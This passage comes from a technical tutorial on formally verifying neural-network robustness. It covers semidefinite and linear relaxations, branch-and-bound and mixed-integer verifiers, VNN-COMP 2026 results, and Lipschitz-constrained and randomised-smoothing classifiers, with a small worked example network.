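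The program's upper bound cannot be lower than 0.241, because the program attains this value when x1 = 0.1e and x2 is a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to e. One can read the entries of P in this solution as averages over two equally weighted cases. In both cases x1 is 0.1, while x2 is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other. When x2 is 0.1, z1 is about 0.171 and z2 about 0.071, and when x2 is −0.1, these values swap. Neither case satisfies the ReLU equations, but the program checks only the averages, in which the errors cancel.

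All three methods give the exact maximum for class C, so the bound for class B determines the largest radius each method can certify. At a radius of ε, the bounds on B's score are 4ε, 3ε and (1 + √2)ε, and the true maximum is 2ε.

| Method | Bound on B's score at radius 0.1 | L_B | Largest radius at which it certifies the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.0625 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
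| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.241 | −0.009 | 0.1035 |
| Exact calculation | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

### Why treating units separately loses so much

Intervals and triangles limit each unit separately. At the input (0.1, 0), the triangle allows z1 to be 0.15 whatever value z2 takes, so both can exceed their true values at once. In the semidefinite program, an output can exceed its true value only if its sum vector is longer than the value it represents. The squared lengths of the two sum vectors can total at most 0.04, so a longer vector for one unit lowers the limit on the other's length.

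For a single unit, the triangle can be tighter than the semidefinite conditions. For example, if a unit's only input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, then at an input of 0 the triangle allows an output of up to 0.075, while the semidefinite conditions allow about 0.087. Later semidefinite programs, such as those that Boyer and colleagues compare, therefore add the triangle's upper line as a condition.

The difference can be very large when there are many units. Raghunathan and colleagues considered the problem of bounding the sum of the outputs of a layer with d inputs and m units, where each weight is randomly +1 or −1 and each input lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's weighted sum lies between −d and d, so the triangle allows every unit to output d/2 even when all inputs are 0. The linear bound is therefore at least md/2.

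The semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, except with a tiny probability. The condition z · z = z · s means that no output vector is longer than its sum vector. The squared lengths of all the sum vectors add up to at most d times the square of the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For random signs, this factor is of order √m + √d. The sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the bound is of order

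√m × √d × (√m + √d) = m√d + d√m

With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, the linear bound is at least 50 million, while m√d + d√m is 2 million. The true maximum is also of order m√d + d√m. With random inputs of ±1, each unit's sum typically has size √d and is positive about half the time, which gives a total of order m√d. Choosing each input's sign to match the total of its weights gives a total of order d√m. The semidefinite bound is therefore too high by at most a constant factor in this example, while the linear bound gets worse as the layer grows. Trained weights are not random, so the gap in a real network has to be measured.

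### The limit of the triangle relaxation

Researchers proposed many methods based on linear conditions in 2017 and 2018, but it was unclear how much these methods could improve. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that all the ones they knew of fit into a single framework. For ReLU networks, the best possible result in this framework comes from applying the triangle to every unit and solving the resulting linear programs exactly.

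They computed this best result for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. It was not much better than the results of the fast methods already available, and it was still far from the results of attacks. They concluded that methods of this kind face an inherent barrier. For class B of the small network, the barrier is 0.3, and no choice of slopes gives a bound below that.

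It is tempting to conclude that a tighter bound has to consider several units together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that this isn't necessary. The triangle relates a unit's output only to its sum, and the paper's tighter conditions relate the output to the individual inputs that make up the sum. In the small network, x1 is at most 0.1 and x2 is at least −0.1, so

z1 = max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ 0.1 + x2

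By the same reasoning, z2 ≤ 0.1 − x2. Adding the two conditions gives z1 + z2 ≤ 0.2, which is the exact maximum. Each condition involves only its own unit.

This works so well here partly because the network is tiny. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such conditions, so a program has to pick out the useful ones. The paper gives a fast way to do this, and its quicker algorithm beat the triangle relaxation's best possible result on a set of standard networks. So the barrier that Salman and colleagues found applies to the triangle relaxation, but other single-unit relaxations can overcome it.

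### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact

The semidefinite bound of 0.241 is also above the true maximum of 0.2. Zhang (2020) showed in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the relaxation gives the exact maximum, and the input that attains it, if it has a single solution and all the vectors in that solution lie along e. The solution for class B doesn't meet this condition, because x2 is at right angles to e.

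Zhang's conditions concern a slightly different problem. Instead of finding the largest margin within a radius, one chooses a target output ẑ and looks for the smallest change to the input x̂ that brings the output within a distance ρ of the target. For a single unit, the relaxation is exact if and only if

ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ))

Suppose the input is −1 and the target output is 1. The relaxation is then exact if ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. For example, at ρ = 0.75 the output has to reach 0.25, so the input must rise by 1.25, from −1 to 0.25, but the relaxation gives only about 1.15.

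For a hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves exactness under either of two conditions. One is that the original output is already within ρ of the target, so no change is necessary. The other requires

ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ to be smaller in size than ẑ_min²/(2ρκ)

Here ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, and κ is a number calculated from W that is large when W stretches some directions much more than others. In practice, every unit in the target must be clearly on, the tolerance must be small, and the original input must not be too far away.

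With several hidden layers, the relaxation is usually loose unless the original output already meets the target. As ρ grows without limit, Zhang's problem becomes the usual search for the nearest misclassified input, and the second condition for a hidden layer then fails. The margin bound can therefore be loose even for a network with one hidden layer, as it is for the small network.

### Faster semidefinite solvers

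In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per digit to solve the semidefinite program on a four-core processor. The matrix P has a row and a column for every input value and every hidden unit, so for a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 200 hidden units it has about a million entries. Chiu and Zhang note that the worst-case running time of a standard solver grows with the sixth power of the number of rows, so a network twice the size can take 64 times as long.

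Their own solver reduces the number of variables by restricting the vectors to a few dimensions. With n rows and vectors of r dimensions, there are about nr numbers to find instead of n²/2, and in their experiments r never had to exceed 10. The restricted problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a point that is not the maximum. However, the solver also produces a multiplier for each constraint, and the certificate is computed from these multipliers instead of from that point. A formula turns any multipliers with the right signs into a valid bound, so the bound holds even when the solution is poor, though it will be looser.

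This method certified 76.2% of images at a Euclidean radius of 1. It took 47 seconds per image on a laptop, about six times as long as the best linear program. At a radius of 1.5, it certified 411 of 1,000 images, compared with 11 for the linear program. Attacks failed on 471.

Splitting the matrix P also saves time. The ReLU conditions only link neighbouring layers, so a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers can replace P. Boyer and colleagues timed both versions on two digit classifiers. Splitting cut the time per image from 6,717 seconds to 559 on the smaller network, and from 48,817 to 906 on the larger one. On a network with 100 classes, even the split version needed about 20 hours for one image, because it solves a separate program for each competing class. Their combined program for all classes took about 35 minutes. It also removes stable units from the matrix, replacing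 each unit that is always on with its linear formula.

Maleki and colleagues relax the matrix condition by selecting a few dozen products per layer and requiring consistency only for the 2 × 2 blocks that contain them. When all three methods use the same limits on the units, the resulting bound lies between the linear and the semidefinite one. On a digit classifier with 500 hidden units, it certified 52.31% of images in about 19 seconds each. The linear bound certified 12.31%, and the full semidefinite program certified 86.15% but took almost five and a half hours per image. Raghunathan and colleagues reported 25 minutes for the semidefinite program on networks of similar size, so running times from different papers don't reliably show which method is faster.

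### Semidefinite bounds inside CROWN

Even the faster solvers are too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 units. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the backward procedure of α-CROWN and uses semidefinite programming only to derive better lines. The method is for Euclidean perturbations, where the usual lines are especially poor because α-CROWN draws them for a box of possible sums. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

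The small network shows the effect at a Euclidean radius of 0.12. The pair of sums (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) then lies in a disc of radius √2 × 0.12, or about 0.17. The triangle treats each sum as an independent value between −0.17 and 0.17, and gives

z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 0.17 ≤ 0.29

This is too high to certify class B. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines but lowers the constant as far as the disc allows, from 0.17 to 0.12. The score of B is then at most 0.24, its true maximum, so B is certified. The formula for the new constant adds only one parameter per layer, and SDP-CROWN typically takes about twice as long as α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

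On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 65,000 units, at a Euclidean radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 test images, taking 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN certified 2.5%. Attacks failed on 72.5%, so SDP-CROWN left 9% undecided. However, the network had been trained so that its outputs could change only slowly with its inputs, which makes it easier to certify.

SDP-CROWN is much weaker on networks without such training. A layer of weights usually turns a ball into a stretched and tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units. The small network avoids this problem because its weights turn a disc into another disc. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and adapts the slopes of the lines to it.

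On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 32/255, this raised the share of certified images from 9% to 39.5%, and the average time from 8 to about 25 seconds. Attacks failed on 63.5% of the images, so about a quarter of all images were still undecided. Splitting the problem into cases raised the certified share to 49%.

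## Deciding the inputs that attacks and bounds leave open

At a radius of 0.1, every attack on the small network fails, but the linear bound on the margin of class B is 0.05, so neither method decides the input. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove robustness or find a counterexample. It can decide such an input by dividing the perturbation set into cases and bounding the margin in each one. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and *complete* if it decides every input given enough time. Linear and semidefinite bounds are sound but not complete. Splitting into cases makes them complete for ReLU networks, although the time required may be impractically long.

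### Splitting a ReLU into two linear cases

Linear bounds are loose because of unstable units, whose sum s can have either sign. Such a unit outputs s when s ≥ 0 and 0 when s ≤ 0. Both are linear functions, so neither case needs a relaxation for that unit. Every altered input falls into at least one of the two cases, so the worst-case margin over the whole set is the larger of the two cases' worst-case margins.

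For class B of the small network, the score is z1 + z2 and the label's score is 0.25. The search goes as follows:

| Case | Upper bound on B's score | Bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 | 0.05 | Split on the sign of x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.2 | −0.05 | Closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.3 | 0.05 | Split on the sign of x1 − x2 |
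| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.2 | −0.05 | Closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 ≤ 0.2 | −0.05 | Closed |

When x1 + x2 is negative, z1 is 0 and the upper line for z2 is tight enough to rule out class B. When x1 + x2 is positive, z1 equals x1 + x2, but z2 is still relaxed and the bound is no better than for the whole square. The second split removes that relaxation too. The resulting three cases cover the square, and class B cannot overtake the label in any of them. Interval arithmetic already ruled out class C, so the network is certified robust on the square.

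This procedure is called *branch and bound*. It saves work because a case can close before the signs of all its unstable units are known. Two units have four combinations of signs, but the search above needed only three cases. In a network with 100 unstable units, closing a case after ten splits can settle 2⁹⁰ combinations at once.

If a case never closes early, the search fixes the sign of every unit in it. The margin is then a linear function of the input, and a linear program finds its exact maximum and an input that reaches it. If that maximum is positive, the input is a counterexample. The search often finds a counterexample much earlier. For class C at a radius of 0.12, the linear program for the whole square already returns the corner (0.12, 0.12) with z1 = 0.24, which is also the network's actual output there. This is the adversarial example that the gradient attack starting from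 (0, 0) missed.

### Choosing what to split

A verifier keeps the open cases in a queue. It takes one out, computes a bound and, if the bound is positive, picks an unstable unit and puts two smaller cases back. The proof is complete when the queue is empty. The choice of unit matters, because splitting on an unhelpful one doubles the number of cases without improving the bounds. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 for five image classifiers, far smaller than the number of possible sign combinations.

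Much of this work goes into computing bounds that fail to close a case. If the relaxation stays the same, further splits can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged, because a smaller case allows fewer combinations of values. With α-CROWN the bound can rise, because the program chooses new slopes for each case and these may be worse, but Ren and colleagues found that this happened in at most 3.4% of steps. Their program therefore fixes several units at once without computing the bounds in between, then searches back through the skipped steps for the first one at which the case closes. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

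A program can also split the range of an input value. Li and colleagues usually choose the value with the largest product of range width and coefficient size in the linear bound. For class B the bound is x1 + 0.2, in which x2 has a coefficient of 0, so this rule splits x1. Where x1 ≤ 0, the new bound on B's score is 0.133, which is low enough to settle that case. Where x1 ≥ 0, the bound is 0.267, which is slightly too high. Halving that range again gives bounds of 0.18 and 0.24, so three cases are again enough. The signs of the hidden units are still unknown in all three, but their sums have narrower ranges, so their triangles are smaller.

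Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, such as controllers for aircraft or robots. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² cases, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split units instead.

The verifier α,β-CROWN handles tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Its fast formula for the maximum of a linear function assumes that the inputs fill a box, but a condition such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 cuts off part of the box. The β refers to a correction for this. Suppose the linear upper bound on some score in this case is x1 + x2, which has a maximum of 0.2 over the whole square. Since −(x1 + x2) is never negative in this case, adding any non-negative multiple β of it keeps the upper bound valid. With β = 1, the sum is 0, which is the true maximum of x1 + x2 in this case.

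### Robustness as a mixed-integer program

General optimisation software can do the same search. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a switch a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. With l and u as the limits on the sum s, the unit's output z must satisfy

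z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua, z ≤ s − l(1 − a), and a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the third condition makes z at most 0, so z = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. If a = 1, the last condition makes z at most s, so z = s. The conditions therefore describe ReLU exactly.

If a can also be a fraction, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation instead. At the relaxed maximum for class B, both switches are 0.75. A solver rejects these fractions and tries a1 = 0 and a1 = 1 separately, which builds the same tree as before.

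Tight limits l and u reduce the number of switches, because a unit that is always on or off doesn't need one. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for the units whose sign is still unknown. They compute the limits separately for each image's perturbation set. When they instead used limits that held for every valid image, the average time per digit on one classifier rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of cases rose from about 2 to 650.

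### The first exact results on MNIST

With this method, Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine exactly how many MNIST test images a classifier gets wrong under changes of limited size. The table shows four networks with the same 4,804-unit architecture, each trained for a different radius. The percentages include images that the network misclassifies without any change.

| Radius | Broken by PGD | Exact share not robust | Earlier upper bound |
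|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Most of the images that had been undecided turned out to be robust, though the proportion fell from 84% at a radius of 0.1 to 58% at 0.4. PGD was nearly exact at 0.1 but missed a fifth of the failures at 0.4. For each network, the verifier took about ten hours on eight processors to check all 10,000 test images, about as long as training the network.

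The running time depended more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 unstable units for a typical digit, compared with 121, and took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, 0.31% of the images were still undecided after the limit of 20 minutes each. On a digit classifier with 500 units, about 298 of them unstable, more than 16% were undecided.

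Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had already used a faster, incomplete method to certify 372 digits that the search could not decide in time on this last network. A complete verifier with a time limit is in practice incomplete, and it may certify fewer inputs than a good bound does. But running it for longer can decide more inputs, whereas a fixed relaxation always gives the same bound.

### Why the search can take exponential time

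Better software cannot remove the problem entirely. Guy Katz and co-workers proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample. But a method that always quickly found one, or showed that none exists, would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all complexity theorists believe no such method exists.

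The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in VNN-COMP 2026, turns logic problems into networks. Each problem is to decide whether the variables in a formula such as "(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or t) and …", with three terms in every bracket, can be set to true or false so that every bracket is true. A formula with v variables and c brackets becomes a network with v inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of c + 2v units.

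A network of this size can use one unit to check each bracket. For (p or q or not r), count the true terms as p + q + (1 − r), and let the unit compute ReLU(1 − count). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the bracket is true and 1 when it is false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every bracket is true. Two more units for each variable x compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these differences over all variables. A counterexample is an input whose first output is at least 1 and whose second output is at most 0, so the counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the formula.

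The linear relaxation doesn't help here until the search starts to split. When every variable is 0.5, each bracket has a count of 1.5, so the first output is 1. The second output should be positive, but the triangle for ReLU(2x − 1) allows an output of 0.5 when x is 0.5, and subtracting that from x gives 0. The relaxation therefore accepts this point for every formula, including those with no solution. Only splitting on the variables can exclude it, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false.

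Not every such problem is hard, even though the worst case is exponential. The benchmark has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers decided all 100 correctly with a limit of about 100 seconds per formula. One of them, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from logic solvers that learns from each failed combination which others to skip. Two other verifiers, NNV and n2v, found solutions to all 50 solvable formulas but could not prove that any of the other 50 had none.

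A network can also be much harder to verify than another that computes the same function. Suppose a ReLU unit's input sum s always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on and outputs s. Replacing it with 2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s) gives the same output but uses two unstable units. The ReluSplitter benchmark creates hard problems by making stable units in existing networks unstable. The number of parameters or layers is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible.

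Verifiers have improved a great deal since Katz and his co-workers wrote Reluplex. Reluplex gives every variable a tentative value, then repairs the network equations that these values break, one at a time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that this is a form of branch and bound, because Reluplex splits a unit into its two linear cases when repairs are not enough. Katz and his co-workers tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

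### VNN-COMP 2026

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and teams choose between more processor cores and a graphics processor. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. Tools get no extra points for finishing early. On each benchmark the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

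The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Not all of the problems concern image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
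|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. An ordinary attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, while most of the proofs need more than one pass of linear bounds. The comparison somewhat understates what the bounds can prove, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve. SuperSimple also has results for only 17 of the benchmarks.

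α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems and had also won in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and switches to a mixed-integer program for some smaller networks. In 2025 its team added a step that discards parts of a case which cannot contain a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that this reduced the running time by more than half when checking the stability of neural controllers.

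Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, including slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". Their other entry, nnenum, an older verifier developed over several years, came eleventh. AI tools can evidently help turn published verification research into a competitive program quickly, though someone without Bak's expertise might not have got as far.

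These scores probably overstate the tools' performance a little. Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, and many benchmarks are reused from earlier years, so the teams have had time to adapt to them. A user with a new network will probably get somewhat worse results.

### Large networks and small transformers

The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks show again that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

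| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

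VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier, is the largest network in the competition. The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and changing only a few values leaves most units stable. The 18 proofs are an engineering achievement, but they don't show that verifiers can certify typical ImageNet networks at the usual radii. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, where many values can only be −1 or 1.

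Vision transformers are image classifiers built from the same kind of layer as language models. The two in the benchmark have two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The radius is 1/255, an eighth of the standard limit. The benchmark's designers removed every image that PGD could attack successfully within 1,000 restarts and every image that simple bounds could certify. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the remaining images undecided.

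The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200. That would be a remarkable advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues also point out that this benchmark would be unlikely to expose a faulty verifier, because known adversarial examples were filtered out. The result therefore needs independent confirmation.

Transformers are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input. ReLU has two linear pieces, so one split makes it exact, but a product has none. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the standard linear bounds for a product ab. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the upper bounds are a − b + 1 and b − a + 1. At a = b = 0 both equal 1, although the true product is 0. Halving both ranges divides the largest error by four, so it is 0.25 when a and b both lie between 0 and 1, but no number of splits removes it.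 The search can still succeed if the true margin is clearly below zero, but it may need many more cases, and the errors add up over thousands of products and several layers.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical alternative for networks that exact methods cannot handle. The tool runs the network on samples from the perturbation set and estimates a range that contains its outputs with a stated probability. The time this takes depends only on how fast the network runs. The result is not a certificate, because a rare adversarial example may produce an output outside the estimated range.

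Work on language models has barely begun. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, tests only a classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that supplies its inputs. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who make up the NeuralSAT team, are working with Thanh Le towards methods for large GPT-type models in *ZonoGPT* (2026). Even the smallest version of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers and over 100 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the vision transformers that verifiers can only partly handle.

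## Classifiers designed to be certified

Linear bounds, semidefinite programs and branch and bound all start from an already trained network, and the proof may take hours or fail. A designer can instead build a classifier whose worst case follows from a short formula. One way is to limit how fast the scores can change with the input. Another is to take a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Both work best for Euclidean perturbations.

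### The Lipschitz constant

A function is *Lipschitz* if there is a number K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Kd. The smallest such K is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. For example, 3x has a constant of 3 and ReLU has a constant of 1, but x² has none because it keeps getting steeper.

Let K_j be the constant of the margin of class j. For every altered input x′ within a distance ε of x,

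m_j(x′) ≤ m_j(x) + K_j ε

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst-case margin, so it can serve as L_j in a certificate. It is at or below zero when the label's lead over class j at the original input is at least K_j ε. If the lead exceeds K_j ε, even a tie is impossible. One run of the network gives all the leads, so the test takes little computation once the constants are known. Dividing each lead by its constant gives a radius for each class, and the smallest is the certified radius.

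In the small network, the label's score is constant, so K_j is the fastest rate at which the competing class's score can change. This rate is 2 for B and √2 for C per unit of Euclidean distance.

| Class | Lead at (0, 0) | Constant | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.22 | √2 | about 0.156 |

The certified radius is 0.125. Both radii match the directly calculated distances to a tie, because each score can rise at its full rate all the way from (0, 0).

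At other inputs the certificate can be loose. At (−0.1, 0) the leads are the same, so the certified radius is again 0.125, but the nearest tie is 0.225 away. Both units stay off until the input has moved 0.1 towards the tie. The constant does not reflect this because it describes the steepest part of the network, wherever that is. For two classes, the certificate would be exact everywhere if the lead always changed at its maximum rate. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to come close to this, called *signed distance classifiers*, whose score is the distance to the class boundary.

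Many papers use a single constant K for the whole list of scores. If the list moves by at most Kε, the difference between any two entries moves by at most √2 × Kε, so Brau and colleagues give the Euclidean radius as the smallest lead divided by (√2 × K). In the small network, K is about 2.29 and the radius is only 0.068. Separate constants for each class are therefore worth using when they are easy to compute.

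### Why multiplying layer constants is loose

Finding a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST*. Designers therefore use an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. A weight matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the small network, the first layer stretches every vector by exactly √2, ReLU has a constant of 1, and B's output weights, (1, 1), have length √2. The product is 2, which in this case is the exact constant.

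The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 3 and x2 by 1/3, and the next multiplies x1 by 1/3 and x2 by 3. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, although together they return every positive input unchanged. With ten such pairs the product is about 3.5 billion, while the true constant is still 1. Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most, but here each layer shrinks that direction. Szegedy's group had already computed such products when it described adversarial examples, and found them very large.

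An *orthogonal* matrix, such as a rotation, preserves the length of every vector. Because it stretches all directions equally, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of two orthogonal layers gives the exact constant of the combined layers, which is 1. Most Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights. They also tend to avoid ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so shortens vectors in a way the bound does not reflect.

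Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the leads and the constants by ten, so it doesn't change any radius. The limit on the constant still matters during training, because the usual loss rewards confident answers, and a network whose scores can change only slowly has to keep its class boundaries far from the training images to become confident. Chiron and colleagues report that a low limit favours robustness and a high one favours accuracy. Their method adjusts the limit during training until the network's confidence matches how often it is right.

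### LipNeXt

In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, presented Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had fewer than a hundred million. A LipNeXt network stores a list of values, called channels, for each position in the image, and repeats a block of five steps:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
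2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of the four directions. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. It reverses the rotation from step 2, applies a second orthogonal matrix and adds a bias.
5. It replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

None of these steps can move two images further apart. Adding the same numbers to both leaves their difference unchanged, shifts and orthogonal matrices preserve its length, and taking absolute values cannot increase it. Finally, the network squares each channel's values, adds them over all positions and takes the square root. This operation also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

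The shifts replace convolutions, the weighted sums of neighbouring pixels that most image classifiers use. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to each channel separately preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. When they removed the shifts from a CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from different positions. Their design also leaves out the attention layers used in transformers, because it is hard to limit how fast the outputs of those layers change.

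Training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier designs rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which it computes from the first few terms of a series. The omitted terms cause small errors, so once per pass through the training data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

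The table shows the certified accuracy of the largest networks on three datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The networks for the two CIFAR datasets were also trained on images made by a generative model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy without changes | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
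| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These were mostly the best results for Lipschitz networks, but they are well below what networks without certificates seem to achieve. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench classifies 87.28% of images correctly under attacks at a larger radius of 0.5. Part of that gap may exist because the attacks missed some adversarial examples. Much of it is probably real, because restricting the layers makes it harder to fit the data.

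Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network on full ImageNet for each of two radii. Certified accuracy was 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 37.6% and 14.2% for earlier Lipschitz networks trained on the same data. But BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% at a radius of 0.14 with generated images added to its training data. At that radius, the extra data helped almost as much as making the network more than twenty times larger.

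Larger networks did consistently better in tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network four times deeper, from 32 layers to 128, raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. On CIFAR, larger networks overfitted and their certified accuracy fell until Hu and colleagues added the generated images.

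### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can use any network as its *base classifier*. It adds noise to each pixel of the input, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to return for the noisy input. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up.

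Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues introduced this certificate, using results from differential privacy, a theory of how much published statistics reveal about individuals. Their radius was smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B.

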